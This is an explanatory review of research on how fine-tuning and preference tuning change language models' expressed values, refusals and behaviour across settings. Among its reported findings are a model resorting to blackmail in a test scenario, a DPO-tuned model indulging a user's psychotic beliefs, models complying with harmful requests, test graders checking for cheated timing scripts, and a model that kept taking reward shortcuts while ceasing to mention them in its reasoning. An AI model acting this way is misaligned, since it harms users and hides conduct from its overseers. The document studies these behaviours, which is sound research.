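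The conversion from log-odds to probability explains a partial shift better. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of a stance, a stance that starts at 30% probability rises to 76%, while one that starts at 3% rises to only 19%. The pattern also depends on the model. Averaged over the topics, it holds for Qwen, but DPO moved the WildChat-trained Llama model slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

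### Ranking 265 values in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short 2026 paper, Sun, Conmy and Engels used a much broader set of values and found a larger role for DPO. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) is a longer account of the project.

The test has 43,960 requests, each written so that an answer has to favour one of two values, though the user mentions neither. The requests cover 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". For every request, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample answers, seven for each value, ranging from strong opposition (0) to strong favour (6). A judge model used these samples as a scale to score Olmo's answer on both values, and the answer counted as favouring the value with the higher score.

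The researchers then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these contests, with values in place of answers, and used the scores to rank the language model's values at each stage. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which introduced the method, reports that such rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of new contests for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. A change in ranking is therefore better evidence of the general direction of a change in expressed values than of how a model will respond to a particular request.

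Olmo's ranking changed most during the SFT stage that taught it to answer directly and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier SFT stage on long reasoning, and least during the final stage, reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the final stage had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

During SFT, which included data on declining harmful requests, values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma rose. During DPO those values fell, while goal orientation, luxury and sexual freedom rose. The researchers describe this as the model becoming safer and then less safe. They also read individual answers and found a case where the model learned in DPO to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs.

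### How refusals can reorder the whole ranking

Many of these changes may come from a single behaviour, refusal. For some values, the sample answers that most favour the value are nearly always refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a protected work. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample answers that were refusals, and compared these scores with how 12 leading models ranked the values. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. A large part of a model's ranking could therefore reflect how readily it refuses.

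For example, suppose that half of the contests between privacy and ambition involve risky requests, where favouring privacy means refusing. The model refuses 80% of these requests before DPO and 40% afterwards. In the other half, it answers every request and favours privacy 50% of the time, both before and after DPO.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy wins, risky requests | 80% | 40% |
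| Privacy wins, other requests | 50% | 50% |
| Privacy wins overall | 65% | 45% |
| Privacy's lead over ambition in the ranking score | +0.62 | −0.20 |

As the model refuses less often, privacy drops below ambition in the ranking of its expressed values, although the model weighs the two exactly as before whenever it helps with a request. The same drop in refusals would also lower intellectual property, child safety and other values that models often express by refusing, so dozens of values could change rank at once.

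Sun and colleagues found that reduced refusal accounted for most of the value change during DPO. They came to this result while trying to predict the changes from the DPO data before any training. For each pair $d$, they took the model's internal activity on the chosen answer, $a(y_w)$, and subtracted its activity on the rejected one. They then measured how far the average difference pointed in the direction $u_i$ associated with value $i$:

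$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \mathbb{E}_d\big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big] \cdot u_i$$

The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. This is impressive for a method that needs no training run, but the researchers think the method was probably detecting the lower tendency to refuse.

A lower tendency to refuse can itself be a change in values, but the ranking can make this one change look like dozens of separate changes.

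To see what else had changed, the researchers built a second version of the test by generating requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and sample answers that contained no refusals. For example, a request might ask how to report a colleague's false expense claims, and an answer could still favour privacy by advising the user to tell only the people who need to know.

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, value changes on this version still correlated with the original refusal scores across the models studied, though less strongly. So refusals don't explain all of the changes, and a broader tendency towards caution may affect even the answers in which a model helps. However, the paper calls its results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive", and the new requests differ from the old ones in more than the absence of refusals.

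### What the labels taught Olmo about refusing

Reversing the labels gives better evidence that the comparisons caused the change. The researchers trained Olmo's SFT model on a smaller subset of the DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The values associated with refusal rose with the swapped labels, while the original labels produced smaller, less predictable changes. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so practice on those prompts can't explain the difference. The pairs must have contained some preference about caution, and it was easier to make this model more cautious than less.

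Another experiment shows that a model's values can shift in the opposite direction from the value gap in its training pairs. The researchers tuned the same SFT model on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. Under the simple account, the model should have become safer, but it became less safe.

Their explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Such a pair doesn't include the refusal the model would otherwise have given, and making the chosen answer more probable can make that refusal less probable. To predict how a dataset will change a model's values, developers therefore need to compare the chosen answers with the model's current answers as well as with the rejected ones.

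Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes a narrower loss of caution in the earlier OLMo 2. The DPO version complied with some harmful requests that the SFT version refused, when the request included a formatting instruction. One example is a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. DPO may have made the model so inclined to follow precise instructions that, on these prompts, the formatting instruction outweighed its reasons for refusing.

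### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that most of the safety-related behaviour they measured in Gemini seems to come from pretraining and SFT together. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the production models.

In tests that posed dilemmas about alignment, a grading model recorded how often Gemini made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware of being tested. Safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. In a programming task, Gemini had to speed up an algorithm, and the grader looked for attempts to cheat the timing script. The team also used graders to check answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from Google AI Studio users, though they warn that many of the flagged problems were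 probably false alarms.

On all of these tests, the SFT-only models behaved very much like the production ones. The team had expected them to differ, and now sees SFT as a promising place to improve safety. They caution against applying the result to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

Some values could have changed even though the rates of unsafe answers are similar. Two models can give unsafe answers equally often but to different requests, and one later training stage can undo the effect of another. The comparison also combines all the training after SFT, so it can't show the effect of preference tuning alone. None of the tests measures how Gemini ranks considerations such as loyalty and privacy when both options are safe.

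### Why the three results differ

| | Llama and Qwen | Olmo 3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | WildChat or Alpaca | The developers' own data, including safety examples | Google's own data |
| Later training | PPO, DPO or SimPO on public preference pairs | DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | All production stages after SFT |
| Measure | Stances on 11 public issues | Ranking of 265 values | Rates of unsafe, misaligned and other behaviour |
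| Main effect of later training | Fewer neutral answers, by amounts that varied with topic and method | Fewer refusals and less cautious values | Little difference overall |

Much of the disagreement arises because the projects measured different values. Bhatia and colleagues found very little difference between chosen and rejected answers in their positions on public issues. The Olmo experiment with reversed labels suggests that the answers in its DPO pairs did differ in caution. A dataset can easily have one difference without the other. For example, two answers about immigration may be equally balanced, while two answers to a risky request differ in whether they help.

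The source of the pairs may also matter. Bhatia and colleagues used older public datasets, while Olmo 3's developers paired answers from strong and weak models. These models may also have differed in how they handled risky requests.

The choice of measure also affects how large a change appears. Stance probabilities have fixed limits, so a model that already gives a neutral answer 95% of the time can't become much more neutral. Ranks don't have this limit, and many of them can change when closely matched values move slightly. DPO changed Olmo's ranking a lot and Llama's stances a little, but because the measures differ, these results don't show which model changed more. To compare them, researchers would have to give both tests to both models.

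In both the Llama and Olmo results, SFT made the model more guarded, with more neutral answers in one and more refusals in the other, and ordinary preference tuning then removed some of that caution. That reduction fits the preference data, in which Arena visitors voted against refusals and HH-RLHF annotators disliked answers that deflected the question. SFT on Alpaca, however, mostly didn't make models more neutral.

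Gemini shows no clear sign of the same reversal. Its later stages may include enough safety training to offset the effect, or its preference data may contain no such preference. Google DeepMind's comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Values inherited from the model that wrote the examples

All three comparisons treat the SFT model as the state before preference tuning. That is correct for the model's own training, but the example answers used in SFT may come from another model that has already gone through preference tuning. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and its caution about opinions may be partly a product of preference tuning at OpenAI. Text-davinci-003, which wrote the answers in Alpaca, had also gone through RLHF. When a Llama model learns from these answers, we observe the change during SFT, but it may have originated in the earlier model's preference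 tuning.

Both datasets came from OpenAI models, but one made the new models more neutral and the other made them more supportive, so this inheritance does not always shift models in the same direction. The prompts, the form of the answers and the particular model that wrote them could all have contributed to the difference.

A follow-up by Google DeepMind separates some of these influences. The team investigated why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour those examples show. They studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini: it often doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

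The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted only with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference came from the model that wrote the answers, which the team calls the teacher.

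The distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. So prompts and answers can each shape a model's behaviour, and which matters more depends on the trait.

The next experiment shows why filtering fails. The team selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, then changed the answers to those prompts and, separately, the answers to the rest.

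| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| Removed | Gemini's | Remains |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Removed | Olmo's | Largely absent |

Removing the date prompts didn't stop the confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's did. Likewise, removing 540 prompts where one of the answers involved role-play didn't stop the blackmail, but replacing Gemini's answers to them did. Without the relevant examples, the model seems to infer how to behave from the rest of its training, where the remaining Gemini answers still suggest how Gemini would behave. Replacement answers give it examples of what to do instead. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased when an otherwise Olmo-written dataset used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, all of which one of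 the models had refused.

These experiments provide limited evidence about values. Date confusion is a mistaken belief rather than a value, the blackmail occurred in an artificial scenario, and the team calls the results preliminary. The team also doesn't know which features of the answers carried the traits. The students didn't simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. Still, the experiments show that a teacher can pass on a tendency through examples that don't openly display it.

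If the SFT answers come from a model that has been through the full production process, a new model can acquire the effects of that process by imitation. SFT-only and production Gemini would then behave alike even if reinforcement learning had originally produced the behaviour. The team also says that once a teacher has learned a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, later models can acquire it more easily.

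If a preference-tuned model wrote the answers in an SFT model's training data, the SFT model is not a clean baseline, even if it was trained on the same prompts as its preference-tuned counterpart. To measure what it inherits from those answers, researchers could have a teacher model's SFT and DPO checkpoints answer the same prompts, then use SFT to train two copies of another pretrained model, one on each set of answers. Any consistent difference in values between the copies would be an effect of the teacher's preference tuning, although neither copy was trained on preference comparisons. Olmo's published checkpoints make this possible, but people would need to have written the answers in the teacher's own SFT data. Otherwise, its SFT checkpoint might already have inherited another model's preference tuning.

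## Whether value changes hold on unfamiliar prompts and tasks

Bhatia and colleagues measured values with direct questions about public issues, and the Olmo researchers used single requests. People who deploy a model also need to know how it will behave in a long conversation, in another language, or as an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as going through a company's accounts.

### Changing one thing at a time

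The transfer test repeats the comparison of a model before and after preference tuning in several settings, each of which differs from the training prompts in one respect. If the shift is smaller in one setting, researchers know which difference was responsible. The table shows how this could work with the colleague's false expense claims.

| What changes | Like the training prompts | Unfamiliar |
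|---|---|---|
| Wording | A worried chat message | A formal email with the same facts |
| Language | English | German |
| Chat template | The usual markers around each turn | Plain text |
| Answer format | Free advice | A choice between "report her" and "talk to her first" |
| Length of conversation | The first message | The tenth message, after nine about other work |
| Role | Advising a user | Finding the claims and deciding whom to message |

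A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Pretrained models often haven't learned one, so the SFT model is a better starting point for the comparison. The last row changes several things at once, because an agent has tools, longer instructions and perhaps no user to please. Researchers can narrow the difference by giving the advising model the same account records as the agent.

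### A transfer ratio

A simple summary is the shift on unfamiliar prompts divided by the shift on prompts like those in training:

$$T = \frac{v_{\text{after}}(\text{unfamiliar}) - v_{\text{before}}(\text{unfamiliar})}{v_{\text{after}}(\text{familiar}) - v_{\text{before}}(\text{familiar})}$$

Here $v$ is the share of answers that favour a given position. A ratio of 1 means the whole shift carried over, 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means the model moved the other way. In the invented results below, $v$ is the share of cases in which the model favours a private talk.

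| Setting | Before | After | Shift (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages like those in training | 40% | 70% | +30 | – |
| Formal email | 44% | 71% | +27 | 0.90 |
| German | 42% | 60% | +18 | 0.60 |
| Choice between two options | 55% | 76% | +21 | 0.70 |
| Tenth message of a conversation | 38% | 53% | +15 | 0.50 |
| Agent deciding whom to message | 5% | 9% | +4 | 0.13 |

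In percentage terms, the change holds well across wordings but seems almost absent when the model acts as an agent. However, the agent started at 5%, where the same shift in log-odds changes the percentage less. In log-odds, the agent's ratio is about 0.50, nearly the same as for the tenth message, which suggests that tuning affected the agent about as strongly as it affected the model late in a conversation. Even so, the percentages show that the agent will still hardly ever choose a private talk.

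The ratio becomes meaningless when the shift on familiar prompts is small. Suppose tuning moves the familiar answers from 50% to 52% and the unfamiliar ones from 50% to 53%. The ratio of 1.5 looks like excellent transfer, but with 500 independent answers per measurement, each shift has a standard error of about three points. The true shift on familiar prompts could therefore be zero or negative, and the ratio could be almost anything. Small shifts will be common with ordinary preference data if the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same positions. Researchers should report both shifts with their uncertainty, and give a ratio only when the shift on familiar prompts is clearly different from zero.

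It also misleads when the model fails at the task. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice benchmark where the model was supposed to return only the letter of its answer. The share of answers beginning with a letter fell from 99% to 70% after SFT and to 10% after DPO. The developers traced the problem to their preference pairs, in which the chosen answer always had to be longer than the rejected one and nothing rewarded following instructions.

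The same failure on a test of values could look like a change of position. If a model picks the private talk 60% of the time before and after tuning, but only 70% of its answers after tuning are readable, a program that counts unreadable answers as "no" will record a fall from 60% to 42%. Training on opinion questions can also interfere with how a model uses answer letters. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that a model tuned on multiple-choice survey questions became less certain and less accurate on almost all of the MMLU topics examined. The paper's hypothesis is that training on the answer letters disrupted the model's use of them on other questions.

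Confusion can also hide a real change. A model that doesn't understand a question in German may choose at random both before and after tuning, which gives a shift of zero whatever happened to its values. Control questions can detect this if they use the same format and have an obvious answer, such as which of the two options involves speaking to the colleague first. If either version of the model fails them, the ratio for that setting is not evidence about values.

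### Consistency is a different question

Most research on values across formats measures whether finished models give matching answers, which is related to transfer but separate from it. Suppose tuning raises the rate at which a model favours a private talk from 60% to 80% in chats and from 10% to 30% in agent tasks. The model is still inconsistent across formats, but the shift transferred completely. If tuning instead raised the rate from 40% to 70% in chats and left it at 70% in agent tasks, the model would become consistent with a transfer ratio of zero.

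Consistency studies are still useful here because they show which changes of setting affect a measurement most. The interest in format goes back to political questionnaires that made models choose from fixed options. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) describes work from 2024 showing that models could answer political questions differently when they could write freely.

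*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model's views stay consistent when the wording changes. It uses 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. The two prompts in a pair frame the same debate from opposite sides, and a judge model scores whether the answers express similar views. Scores varied widely among the leading models. Gupta and colleagues also describe a trade-off between refusing and expressing a value system, which matters for a transfer test because a model that declines both prompts gives no positions to compare.

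Nair and Wang come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They tested the pretrained and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action is linked to several of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. They counted each choice as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's values, and scored the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. For long answers, they asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values the models most preferred. A value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

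In the pretrained models, scores from the short choices correlated very weakly with scores from the long answers. Tuning raised the correlation, but it remained low. Tuning also made long answers on everyday dilemmas more consistent when the number of arguments varied, but it didn't reliably do so on public issues such as crime and automation. Most of the tuned models had gone through DPO, one through RLHF, and one, Mistral 7B, through SFT alone. Mistral 7B was among the least consistent, but so was OLMo 7B, which had gone through DPO. These comparisons combine SFT with preference tuning, so we can't tell which stage helped.

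A weak correlation doesn't prove that the values differ, because noise also lowers it. If $r$ is the true correlation between two sets of scores, the expected one is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, then even identical values give an observed correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang did repeat the long test by sampling ten answers to each prompt, and OLMo's scores varied a lot between samples. Its weak correlation across formats may therefore reflect the lack of any stable ranking. The long test also asked for arguments in order of preference, so it measured something closer to a model's description of its values than to the advice it would normally write.

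### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can also endorse a value when asked and then choose against it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this for 56 values in 132 scenarios, one for each pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, health and religion. For each value and scenario, GPT-4o-mini and six other models first rated their agreement with the value, then chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The researchers averaged each response over eight versions of the prompt.

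The models' statements and actions conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues call the gaps alarming, partly because the F1 scores were only 0.18 to 0.56. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of actual cases that the prediction finds. They calculated it for "disagree", which made up only 20–30% of responses, and a rare category tends to lower the score. They acknowledge that guessing would score about 0.3. Two unrelated sets of answers that each contained 70–80% "agree" would match 58–68% of the time, so the models' match rate of 81–86% is clearly better than chance. Still, mismatches are too frequent for a statement to reliably predict any particular choice.

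*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which ranked 16 values instead of checking them one by one, found a larger gap between the values models state and those their choices imply. It ranked the values first by asking models to choose between two named values at a time, then by the models' choices in dilemmas about risky AI conduct. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

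The models' choices were more consistent than their statements. Claude's choices across five kinds of situation had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while its statements across five question templates had an alpha of 0.55. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. So a model may act on fairly stable priorities and still describe them badly.

However, the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the test allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 16 values, using 3,000 of these dilemmas. It compared forced choices with a version in which models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

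| Options when stating values | Options when choosing actions | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Varies widely by model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two plus neutral answers | Two | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two plus neutral answers | Two plus neutral answers | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline to rank two values, between 48% and 100% of their stated answers were neutral. The remaining comparisons, on which the model had a definite preference, predicted its actions much better. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so few decisive ones that the ranking of their choices became unstable. Llama's 0.2 includes comparisons in which it may have had no preference, while the 0.7 covers only those in which it had one, so neither figure is the true consistency of its values.

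This can make before-and-after tests misleading. SFT on WildChat made models more neutral, and later preference tuning partly reversed this. If the ranking excludes neutral answers, such a change alters which comparisons are left, so the ranking can move even if every underlying preference stays the same. Researchers therefore need to report the share of neutral answers separately, as they do with refusals.

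### From a choice to a reply, and from advice to action

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models write advice instead of selecting an action from a list, which is still a multiple-choice test. They collected 4,941 dilemmas that mention no values explicitly. For each dilemma, a model said whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, including security, tradition and achievement. It then wrote a reply, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and a judge model labelled the values the reply expressed. The table shows how well the model's stated positions agreed with the judge's labels on 500 dilemmas, as an F1 score averaged over the three labels.

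| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Reply after reasoning | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Having the models reason before replying lowered agreement in three of the four. GPT-4o often raised values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but took no stance on them in its reply. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour socially acceptable answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test any models before post-training.

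Part of the low agreement probably comes from the scoring. The researchers counted any value a reply didn't mention as neutral, so a model that endorses security, kindness and independence but writes a short reply only about security will seem neutral on the other two. The judge model also agreed with human labels only moderately well (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect), which limits how high the scores could go. These problems affect the comparison between direct and reasoned replies less, because both were scored the same way.

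A model's written advice may not show which values it will act on. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) presents the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks that an agent carries out in a working software environment. Each task comes with two reference solutions, one for each value, and a list of observable steps that distinguish them, so agents are graded on their actions rather than their explanations. Each of four leading models showed very different value profiles in the two formats. The paper concludes that control over an agent's values is shifting from model training towards the surrounding software.

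That may be right, but a different profile doesn't show that training has little effect on agents. An agent's instructions could add the same amount of caution before and after preference tuning, and then the shift from tuning would transfer fully. Running the benchmark on the SFT and DPO versions of one model would be a good way to check this. PRISM-X tested whether the gain from tuning extended to an unseen subject, but it measured users' approval in conversation rather than the model's conduct.

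### How much fine-tuning contributes to each response

Another approach looks inside the network to see whether fine-tuning is doing less on unfamiliar prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, used the fact that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running state. If $x_l$ is the tuned model's state on reaching layer $l$, the next state splits exactly into

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{f^{\text{PT}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{pretraining part}} + \underbrace{f^{\text{FT}}_l(x_l) - f^{\text{PT}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuning part}}$$

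where $f^{\text{PT}}_l$ is the layer in the pretrained model and $f^{\text{FT}}_l$ is the same layer after fine-tuning. Adding up each part over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, gives two vectors, $P$ and $F$. The tuning contribution is

$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\|F\|_1}{\|P\|_1 + \|F\|_1}$$

in which $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. If that sum is 8 for the pretraining part and 2 for the fine-tuning part, TuCo is 0.2.

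Nuti and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning part affects behaviour by multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran. Raising it by 25% in Llama 2 13B increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, and other political and religious positions also changed with the factor. They infer that the tuning data represented Christian beliefs strongly, but the experiment can't establish this because a larger factor also amplifies everything else that fine-tuning changed.

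TuCo was lower on text unlike the tuning data. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random passage of web text at least 89% of the time, and in the ninth it did so 63% of the time. English requests generally scored higher than their translations into Swahili or Malayalam, although two models scored lower in Japanese than in those rarer languages. Jailbreaks also tended to lower TuCo, usually more when they succeeded. This fits the idea that values learned in tuning can lose influence in settings the tuning data did not cover.

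TuCo measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution, not its direction. A high score could come entirely from layout, and a small contribution could be enough to reverse a recommendation. TuCo also runs both the original and tuned versions of each layer on the tuned model's state. If fine-tuning changes an early layer and the original later layers respond to that change, their response counts as pretraining. The two parts therefore add up exactly, but they don't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues compared pretrained models with finished ones. Replacing the pretrained model with an SFT model would isolate the contribution of preference tuning, and researchers could then check whether that contribution shrinks in the same settings as the transfer ratio.

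### A change in words without the same change in conduct

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example of training that changed what a model wrote much more than what it did. The report analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The analysis looked for shortcuts, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. Ordinary preference tuning works from comparisons between answers and does not act directly on written reasoning in this way.

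In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage reporting that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

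If the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted words would have seen a large improvement, even though conduct had become somewhat worse.

Preference tuning could produce a milder version of this if annotators reward answers that sound principled but never see what the model does afterwards. In a transfer test, such a model's stated values and advice would shift a lot, but its ratio for action would be near zero.

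### People are inconsistent too

People show the same inconsistency. As Shen and colleagues note, psychologists have documented the gap between people's values and actions for decades, especially on environmental questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) adds that economists have long known that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. Stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while choices also reflect constraints and trade-offs. We don't usually conclude that someone who recycles less than they say they should has no environmental values.

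We would expect some variation even from a person with settled values. Someone who cares about both loyalty and honesty might tell a friend to speak privately to the colleague, but report the same claims when working as the company's auditor, because the role changes which duty is stronger. A model that makes the same distinction could have a low transfer ratio from advice to action even if what it learned was not superficial.

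People can have a reason to decide differently when their role or the stakes change, but normally not when only the language or the order of the options changes. If tuning makes a model favour the private talk in English but not in German, and the model passes the control questions in both languages, the most likely explanation is that it learned the recommendation for a limited set of prompts.
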